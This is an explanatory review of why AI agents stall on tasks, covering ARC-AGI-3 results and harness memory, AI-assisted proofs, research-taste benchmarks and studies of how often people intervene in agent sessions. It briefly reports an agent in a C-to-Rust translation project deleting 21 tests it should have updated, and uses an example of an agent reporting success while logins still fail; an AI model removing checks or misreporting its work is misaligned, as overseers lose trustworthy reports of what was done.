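"Novel" can mean several things, and the evidence on whether novelty causes stalls is different for each. A common explanation is that agents stall when a problem is too new. On this view, the model can fix the kinds of bugs that appeared in its training data but loops on others, so a person should expect to step in whenever a problem is novel.

### Four senses of "novel"

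The faulty auth.ts file is a new instance of a familiar kind of problem, since the model has seen plenty of login bugs but never this exact file. In a game without instructions, the agent must discover unfamiliar rules by playing. An open conjecture in mathematics has well-known rules but no known answer. Other tasks, such as choosing the more promising of two research proposals, have no agreed measure of success.

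| Sense of "novel" | Example | Does the agent know the rules? | Does anyone know the answer? | Is success cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a familiar kind | Another bug in a login file | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Unfamiliar rules | A game without instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unsolved problem | An open conjecture | Yes | No | Often, if a computer can check the proof |
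| No agreed measure | Choosing a research direction | Partly | No | No |

The claim that agents loop because a problem is novel rests on three premises:

1. The problems on which agents stall are novel.
2. Agents stall more often on novel problems than on familiar ones of equal difficulty.
3. The novelty itself causes the extra stalls, and not something that tends to come with it, such as a lack of information or of any way to check the work.

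A test of whether novelty causes stalls has to compare novel and familiar problems of equal difficulty, because unsolved problems are usually hard. If an agent fixes a login bug but fails to prove a famous conjecture, we learn very little about the effect of novelty.

### Familiar work also produces stalls

In the weakest sense of "novel", every bug is novel because it is a new instance. The first premise is then true, but it doesn't explain why agents stall, since the bugs they fix in a few steps are novel too.

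Models and agents often stall on problems that aren't novel in any stronger sense. Duan and colleagues' models looped on square roots, Kim and colleagues' agents threw away correct repairs to ordinary Python bugs, and small models in *TIDE* looped in a simple grid puzzle.

Agents' success also varies widely between kinds of work that are all routine for the people who assign them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI company does both kinds of work every day. The coding tasks may be harder, but then difficulty explains the gap without novelty.

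### Unfamiliar rules: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, launched in March 2026 to test how agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, which object it controls and what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones into harder puzzles, but people can solve every game. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organizers run, and 55 reserved for a competition.

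The scoring rewards agents that learn quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, distinguishes exploration, in which the player learns how the game works, from execution, in which the player carries out a plan. The score counts the actions spent on both. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)²).

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took, and *h* is roughly the median number taken by first-time human players who finished the level. An agent that finishes with twice as many actions as this human baseline scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero.

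Each level's weight in the game score is its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as the human player and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29%. If it needed twice as many actions as the human on those levels, it scores 7%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by finishing the early ones in very few actions.

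A low score is therefore weak evidence of looping, because it can come from an agent that finished the game after a lot of careful exploration or from one that pressed the same useless button for hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula counts only actions in the game, however long the agent thinks between them.

When the benchmark came out, frontier models scored under 1%, which seemed to strongly support the second premise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

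The scores then rose very fast. The November figures below come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
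| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

### What the adapted setup changed

The games and the scoring formula were the same in both setups. The difference was in what the model could remember.

When OpenAI's researchers read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in July, they found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarizes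 old moves instead of dropping them. The score on the public games roughly tripled, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness for its model's low score, but ARC Prize also found a large difference when it ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, Astra carried forward only what it had written in its notes, and it scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. Effort probably mattered less there because extra reasoning partly makes up for lost memory, and the adapted setup let the model keep its memory.

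*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the agent software company Strands Agents, reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% in the standard setup to 99.95% in the company's own harness. The company is advertising its product, and its harness may help in ways besides preserving memory.

These comparisons are strong evidence against the third premise. The rules were equally unfamiliar in both setups, yet most of the failures disappeared with the adapted one. The agents had trouble learning the rules largely because the harness kept deleting what they had learned.

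Agents often do better with a clean context, as noted earlier, but in a game without instructions, unlike in *TIDE*'s FrozenLake puzzle, the past moves are the only source of knowledge about the rules. Unfamiliar rules therefore make an agent more vulnerable in this one respect, since a harness that loses the record of those moves does far more damage than on a familiar task.

Memory is only part of the explanation, because scores in the standard setup also climbed from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Models became better at keeping notes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, invented a shorthand for each game that used a few symbols to record where the objects were and which controls moved them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception, rather than planning, determines results on the benchmark. If so, an agent may fail because it misreads the grid, before the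 novelty of the rules matters.

The games may also have become less novel to the models. Developers have had the 25 public games since March and could have built many similar ones for training. Models are unlikely to have memorized the semi-private games, which remain unpublished, but for a model that has practiced on hundreds of similar puzzles, these games are closer to new examples of a familiar type. It is hard for people outside the companies to tell how much of the improvement comes from such practice.

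By September, AI had overtaken people on the number of actions needed to complete a level, a measure on which ARC Prize had expected the gap to last longer. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that models would need far more exploration than people even in games they could finish. Instead, it found that once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A stall in these games is thus mostly a failure to work out the rules. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that much real work is neither.

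### Problems nobody had solved

Any frontier model's training data covers the rules of mathematics, but by definition it can't contain the solution to an open problem. If this kind of novelty caused agents to stall, they should rarely solve such problems. But in 2026 they solved several famous ones, with varying amounts of human help.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents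 carried out a human strategy; otherwise, they may have found the strategy themselves.

The human role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is clearer. Alpöge released the proof on November 20. According to his description, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He therefore intervened early, when choosing a direction matters most. Nobody has reported a comparable attempt without guidance, so we can't tell whether Claude would have stalled without him.

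Neither account describes in much detail how the agents behaved when they were making no progress. A smaller result is better documented. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the attempts almost one by one.

The problem concerns a cube of points with *m* points along each side. Three arrows leave each point, each leading one step in a different direction, and an arrow that leaves the cube reenters on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once, using a rule that works for every *m* greater than 2. Knuth had a solution for *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16, so a general rule probably existed.

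Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to record the result of each program in a file before starting the next. Claude made 31 attempts, which it called explorations, in about an hour. It tried simple formulas, which failed, and an exhaustive search, which was too slow. It then found individual solutions with a randomized search, but after exploration 25 it noted that this method would never produce a general rule and that it needed "pure math". Claude came close to an answer in exploration 27, but in exploration 29 it proved that this approach could not work. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution it had found in exploration 20 and noticed a pattern. In the next exploration, it turned the pattern into a rule that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers checked the rule for every odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof.

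Several of the thirty explorations that found no solution still ruled something out or produced a result that Claude later used, so the thirty were not an unproductive loop. Keeping records probably helped, because Claude's breakthrough depended on an old result. Stappers had to insist that Claude keep them, and he reminded it to document its progress after every two or three programs. He also restarted the session several times when Claude stopped on random errors, losing some of the earlier results. None of the interventions in Knuth's account of the odd case supplied a mathematical idea.

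Then Stappers asked for the even sizes, and Claude got stuck. Eventually it could no longer write and run its own programs correctly, which Stappers called "very weird", and he stopped the search. On March 2 he tried again for about four hours. Claude made some progress but spent the last part mostly on speeding up its search instead of looking for a general rule. This time Stappers supplied an idea, which was to use a solver from Google's OR-Tools software. With it Claude could find individual solutions within seconds, but it still didn't find a general rule.

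Other people got further with other models. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a program that worked for every even size he tested from 8 to 200. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that Ho says needed no editing. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude models that shared data, found a much simpler rule.

Nobody had published a general solution to either the odd or the even case, and a short program could check a proposed rule in both. The same model solved the odd case within an hour but stalled on the even one. The lack of a published solution can't explain that difference. Difficulty is a better explanation, since Ho found the pattern for even sizes far more complex. The length of the session might also have contributed to the strange breakdown at the end of the first attempt, but Knuth gives no cause for it.

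### What parallel search can hide

There is a serious objection to using these successes as evidence. With 10,000 agents on one problem, nearly all of them could get stuck and the project would still succeed. If each run has an independent chance *p* of finding the proof, then

chance that at least one of *N* runs succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.05% and *N* = 10,000, the project has a 99.3% chance of success, although on average 9,995 of the runs fail. A headline reporting the project's success would be the same if half the runs had succeeded.

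The assumption of independence is too simple, because agents on a team can share what they find, and a failed run that rules out an approach may save the others time. But the objection is right that we can't tell from the total number of agents and hours how often a single agent stalled. There is also a second selection effect, because companies announce the problems their agents solve and have less reason to list the ones on which a similar effort failed. The first problem is smaller in Knuth's note, which describes one line of work and includes the failures. But Knuth wrote the note because the attempt on odd sizes succeeded, so it is also selected for success.

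The mathematics cases therefore show that agents can make progress on some unsolved problems, but not whether a single agent is more likely to stall on an unsolved problem than on an equally hard solved one. To find out, researchers would need the trajectories of all the runs, including runs on problems that remained unsolved.

The objection also shows why checking matters. Thousands of stalled runs are acceptable if a computer can pick out the one correct proof. If 10,000 agents each proposed a direction for a research group, people would have to read the proposals, and they might not agree.

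### Tasks with no agreed measure of success

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 could do difficult work when the goal was fixed and the result could be checked, but was worse at deciding what the goal should be. In June 2026, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model could solve. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

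METR has since tested such judgment more directly. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) included a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended work, including a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

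According to the same summary, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are compatible only if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. Either way, the models improved, so agents' weakness on such tasks can lessen.

A second line of evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The test used only ratings that the researchers felt strongly about and only proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked the proposal researchers rated higher in 60% of pairs, compared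 with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for chance. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports results for three newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it.

The comparison with people has an important weakness. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models couldn't. According to the reply, this is true, but varying a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to give it a chance to reconsider. Before discussion, the researchers' choices matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The labels also record what experts preferred, and nobody has carried out all the proposals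 to see which would have worked.

TASTE also doesn't measure stalling, since each model makes only one choice. Its relevance to stalls is indirect. An agent that can't tell a better proposal from a worse one can't know whether its latest revision is an improvement, so it may revise for days without getting anywhere, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did.

### When research comes with a score

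*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. In each of eight new, open-ended tasks, the model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model then chose the next one. Every model used the same coding agent, so programming skill couldn't affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI processor, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

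Jaffe and Sherburn measured "experimental taste" by the computing time needed to reach a given score. A researcher who matches a human expert's score using half the computing time for experiments has twice the expert's taste. The human standard was demanding because they recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used only the best attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40.

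The true advantage is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have followed a slower trend, doubling every 14.6 months. A model can therefore get much faster at reaching a known level of performance without going far beyond it.

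TasteVal and TASTE have similar names but test very different tasks. In TasteVal, the model works on a fixed research problem that is new to it and has an agreed score. Every experiment returns a result, so a model that starts in a bad direction can find out and change course. In TASTE, the model must judge from a written proposal whether the research would be worthwhile, without running anything. Academics have long made such choices, but there is no agreed way to score them. The models did well on TasteVal and poorly on TASTE, which is the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

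### Does feedback matter more than familiarity?

This pattern suggests a rival explanation, that agents do well where reliable feedback is easy to get. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* calls a version of this the standard explanation for the gap between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can distinguish good results from bad. Feedback also matters while an agent is working, because the agent can respond to a failed test or a rejected proof by trying something else.

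The best evidence comes from unfamiliar tasks that give clear feedback and familiar tasks that don't. ARC-AGI-3 games have unfamiliar rules, but every action has a visible effect and the agent sees when it reaches a new level. The best models now beat most people at them. Models learn from text that contains many philosophical arguments, but no program can check which argument is better, and METR found models weaker than people at scoring them. LongCLI-Bench offers a more controlled comparison because it changed only the feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about twice as many of its tasks with test results as without.

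OpenAI's account of its own work also fits. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. But this division of labor could also reflect what the company is willing to delegate. In November, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. That comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of verifiability.

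Feedback doesn't fully explain the stalls either. Claude could check its rules for even sizes in Knuth's problem as easily as its rules for odd sizes, but it still got stuck on the even ones. An agent can learn from a check that an idea has failed, but it has to come up with the next idea itself. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that it also has to remember the feedback.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested a list of task features that might make agents strong or weak, using METR's data, and found no significant effect in the expected direction. The most promising candidates had small effects, one of them the opposite of what was expected. Because the margins of error were wide, the analysis neither supports the feedback explanation nor rules it out.

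Noise in the scoring could also explain some of the models' apparent weakness on tasks that no program can check. Researchers have to score these tasks by human opinion, and human opinions differ. Even a perfect judge of research proposals would disagree with many of the labels in TASTE if the experts were wrong about them. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the weakness, because other researchers agreed with the same labels far more often than the models did.

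Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving agents familiar and unfamiliar problems of matched difficulty, with a reliable check on half of each group, and counting how many runs stall in each of the four combinations. Until someone does this, the evidence that missing feedback causes stalls is stronger than the evidence that novelty does, but it rests on comparisons between tasks that differ in many other ways.

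## How often people intervene, and in what way

When an agent lacks feedback or a fresh idea, a person can often supply it. Estimates of how often people intervene range from once in several hundred actions to some form of objection after nearly half of all prompts. Much of that range exists because researchers counted different things.

### Five ways to step in

Suppose again that a user has asked an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The user may have to allow each command before the harness runs it (approval), or may stop the agent in the middle of a turn (interruption). If the agent reports success, the user may reply that logins still fail (correction). The agent may also stop to ask which of two login methods to keep, and the user answers. The user may also open the file and fix the code by hand (takeover).

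An intervention here is a human input during a task that changes what the agent knows, does or aims at. A refusal counts, but routine approval doesn't, because the agent does what it was going to do anyway. The five kinds of intervention overlap. Someone who interrupts an agent usually corrects it as well, and a takeover may last for two clicks before the agent carries on.

Neither the original request nor a prompt that starts a new job is an intervention, but in real sessions these are hard to tell apart from corrections. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. If a user writes "now add a test for expired logins", the agent may have forgotten the test, or the user may have reached the next item on a list.

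People often intervene for reasons other than rescuing a stuck agent. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly because it had departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Asked when an agent should check in with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

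### Measuring shared control

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, studied people and agents who took turns acting on the same web page. They treated each unbroken stretch of human actions as one intervention and calculated four measures for each user, over all of that user's tasks. One was how far into a task the user's actions came on average. The other three were:

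frequency = number of interventions ÷ number of actions by either party

intensity = number of human actions ÷ number of agent actions

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acts again ÷ all interventions.

Suppose an agent takes six actions in an online shop, the user takes two to choose a size, the agent takes three more, and the user clicks the button to pay. The user intervenes twice in twelve actions, so the frequency is 17%. The user takes three actions and the agent takes nine, so the intensity is 33%. The agent acts again after only one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 50%. The final click lowers the handback rate even though there was nothing left to hand back.

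Twenty participants each did twenty web tasks, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or act in its place.

The reported intensity was 21.6% for the set tasks and 16.1% for the participants' own. These figures are uncertain. Dividing the paper's total of 1,476 human actions by its 2,748 agent actions gives 54%, while its averages per task give 23% and 15%. The results table also describes intensity as a share of all actions, which contradicts the formula.

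Guo and colleagues sorted their twenty participants, who all used the same agent, into four styles. Hands-off users let the agent run almost undisturbed. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and kept trading control with the agent, while collaborative users made short, early interventions and handed control back. Because the researchers chose the number of groups and had only twenty participants, this is better evidence that users differ than that they come in four types. Still, it shows that how often people intervene depends partly on the user, not only on the agent.

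Some participants stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or kept repeating an invalid action. Others had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed only when they saw the agent choosing. Some pages also had menus or CAPTCHAs that the agent couldn't handle.

The researchers trained models to predict these interventions, with limited success. People stepped in at about 37 of the 251 steps in the test data, so a program that never predicted an intervention would be right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model matched that accuracy. Its reported rates imply that it caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

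### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has far more data, most of it from people using Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that rose to over 40%.

Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. Users who review each action before it runs can reject a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who let Claude run have to watch it and stop it when something goes wrong.

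That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input. The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start.

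Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, based on Claude's classification of the sessions. Better models, improvements to the software or greater skill among the staff could explain both changes. The average also doesn't account for session length. If sessions became shorter, staff could have intervened less per session but just as often per hour.

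The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A 5% interruption rate per turn therefore mostly describes work that lasts less than a minute or two, and it is a poor measure of how often people interrupt an agent that has been running for half an hour.

When people use Claude through other companies' software, Anthropic sees individual tool calls rather than whole sessions. Claude judged that people were involved in some way in 87% of these calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds, so the hardest work can get the least step-by-step supervision.

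### Questions, interruptions and objections

In benchmarks, agents seldom ask for clarification unless invited to. Anthropic found that in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Some of those questions may still have been unnecessary or badly timed, and features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may have affected how often it asked.

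By contrast, users in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, interrupted the agent more often than it stopped on its own. The two sources may define an agent's stop differently, or their users may give agents different kinds of work, so it is unclear which pattern is typical.

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common ones.

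| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
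| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The category closest to a stalled agent, "slow, hanging or doing too much", accounts for 17% of interruptions, but it also includes agents that were merely slow. Another 19% came from users who had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. None of these reasons implies that the agent had failed. The listed categories cover only 68% of interruptions.

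Counting interruptions also misses most corrections. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted at a rate of 3.5% to 5.2% but pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They usually let the agent finish and then objected to the result, even when they left all the code writing to the agent.

### What people decide

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

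A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions after each prompt. If every prompt after the first counted as an intervention, such a session would have three interventions, close to the average for Anthropic's staff in December 2025. But all three prompts could be routine next steps, so an average per session is hard to interpret unless the study specifies what it counted.

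The study also suggests that some people's interventions achieve more than others'. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Prompts from apparent experts each set off about 12 actions, and those from novices about 5. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts, and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

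Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, which rules out some other explanations. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look less expert just because the session is going badly.

### Longer tasks

Most of those sessions were short. For longer work, OpenAI reported in September 2026 on its researchers' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. Over half had involved at least one intervention. An automated classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI did not say what counted as an intervention.

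OpenAI concludes that agents still need substantial steering, especially on complex tasks. Some of the effect of task length is simple arithmetic, however. If every hour's worth of work had a 12% chance of drawing an intervention, the chance of at least one would be 12% for a one-hour task and

1 − 0.88⁶ = 54%

for a six-hour task, even though the later hours were no harder than the first. The measure also treats a task with one brief clarification the same as one with twenty corrections.

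*Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used AI agents to build an AI model of the same name. Fifty-six participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of their tasks. Of the 588 difficulties with a recorded response, people helped overcome 76.0%, agents recovered alone from 23.0%, and 1.0% remained unresolved.

People mostly supplied information. They added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of the 588 cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%, or about four cases.

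Participants reported only the worst difficulty, so the 76.0% is not the share of all difficulties that required a person. An agent that fixed twenty small errors alone and got help with one large one would count only as having been helped. Participants may also remember their own contributions better than problems the agent fixed while they were doing something else. The very low share of unresolved difficulties may mean abandoned tasks rarely entered the records.

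People intervened after the work was finished more often than they took over in a crisis. Among 354 tasks whose main output needed substantial revision, the AI revised it after human feedback in 75.4%, and a person edited it directly in 19.2%.

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), where agents translated six programs from C to Rust, the user also helped mainly in words and never edited the code. The user intervened 29 times, between 1 and 11 times per program, and spent roughly five minutes each time. Ten of the interventions clarified the task. Six corrected agents that had gone wrong, including one that removed 21 tests it should have updated and one that spent three rounds producing analysis instead of code.

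The agents escalated 125 problems, but only 29 reached the user. Another part of the system, which stood in for the user, resolved the other 96. A low number of interventions can therefore mean that the agents rarely needed help or that another program provided it.

Takeovers may be rare in these projects because editing thousands of lines by hand takes much longer than writing the agent a sentence. Guo and colleagues found a group of users who tended to take over on web pages, where the user can finish a task with one click.

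### Interventions in a regulated company

In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) counted interventions at Zafin, which makes software for banks. They used Zafin's own system for managing agents on 49 real requests to improve two products. The mean was 2.9 interventions per request and the median was 2, so a few requests must have needed much more help than the rest. The more complex product averaged 3.0 and the simpler one 2.6, a small difference for samples of 30 and 19 requests.

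The workflow lets people review the request, the plan and the result. Daya and colleagues counted the times a person had to "steer, clarify, or intervene", but it is unclear whether this includes routine approvals at these reviews. If every request had passed all three reviews and every approval had counted, the median would have been at least three. The median of 2.9 therefore probably excludes at least some approvals and understates the time people at Zafin spent on supervision.

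### Help needed once and help needed every time

Some help only has to come once. If a user tells an agent which command runs the tests and the harness stores the answer, the agent never has to ask again. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, a report on a harness for research in materials science, separate such help from the rest:

*H* = *H*_cap + *H*_run.

*H* is the total number of interventions. *H*_cap is the number that permanently extend what the system can do, and *H*_run is the number that every new project will need.

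The team tested the harness on one project, a several-week study of how zinc and copper atoms arrange themselves on a catalyst's surface. The agents made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times, or about once every 855 calls. Four interventions were technical corrections, which the team turned into reusable instructions. The other twelve were the original research objective, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or choices between possible directions. The definition used here excludes the original objective, which leaves 15 interventions.

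If people made the four corrections in the first of ten similar projects and reused them in the rest, and each project needed twelve other interventions, the average would fall from 16 to 12.4 interventions per project. This assumes that later projects have no new technical faults. Fei and colleagues report that the four problems never recurred, but they ran only one project, and research on a different material might well cause new ones.

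The number of interventions is also a poor measure of their importance. One of the nine decisions moved computing time from a low-priority calculation to a new series of tests, after an auditing agent noticed that the draft's central claim rested on an unfair comparison. The tests overturned that claim, yet the decision counts the same as a correction about which processors to use.

Even with complete logs, it can be hard to tell whether a person or the system fixed a problem. One of the four technical problems was a calculation that restarted from a damaged file, failed and started again, all while occupying a processor. The main text of *MatHarness* presents the repair as an example of the system correcting itself, but the appendix lists it among the human corrections and refers to a "one-time human diagnosis".

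### Why the figures have no meaningful average

The table collects the main figures. Where a study gives no dates for its data, the table gives the date of publication.

| Study | What it measured | Result | Population | Period | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Human actions per agent action | 21.6% on set tasks, 16.1% on users' own | 20 people, 400 web tasks | Published February 2026 | University researchers, from action logs |
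| Anthropic | Interventions per session | 5.4, falling to 3.3 | Anthropic staff | August–December 2025 | The developer, from its own usage data |
| Anthropic | Share of turns interrupted | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Claude Code users | Late 2025 to early 2026 | The developer, from usage logs |
| *SWE-chat* | Share of prompts after which users push back | About 46% | Real coding sessions | Published April 2026 | Outside researchers, from session records |
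| *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* | Interventions per program | 1 to 11, mean 4.8 | Six programs | Published June 2026 | The system's developers, from logs |
| OpenAI | Share of successful 4–8 hour tasks with an intervention | Over half | OpenAI's research staff | January–July 2026 | The developer, with an automated classifier |
| *Atria Dawn* | Share of recalled difficulties overcome with human help | 76.0% of 588 | 56 participants in one AI project | Published September 2026 | The model's developers, from participants' memory |
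| Daya and colleagues | Interventions per request | Mean 2.9, median 2 | 49 requests at Zafin | Two months, published 2026 | The company, on its own product |
| Fei and colleagues | Interventions per research project | 16 | One project | Several weeks, published 2026 | The system's developers, from logs |

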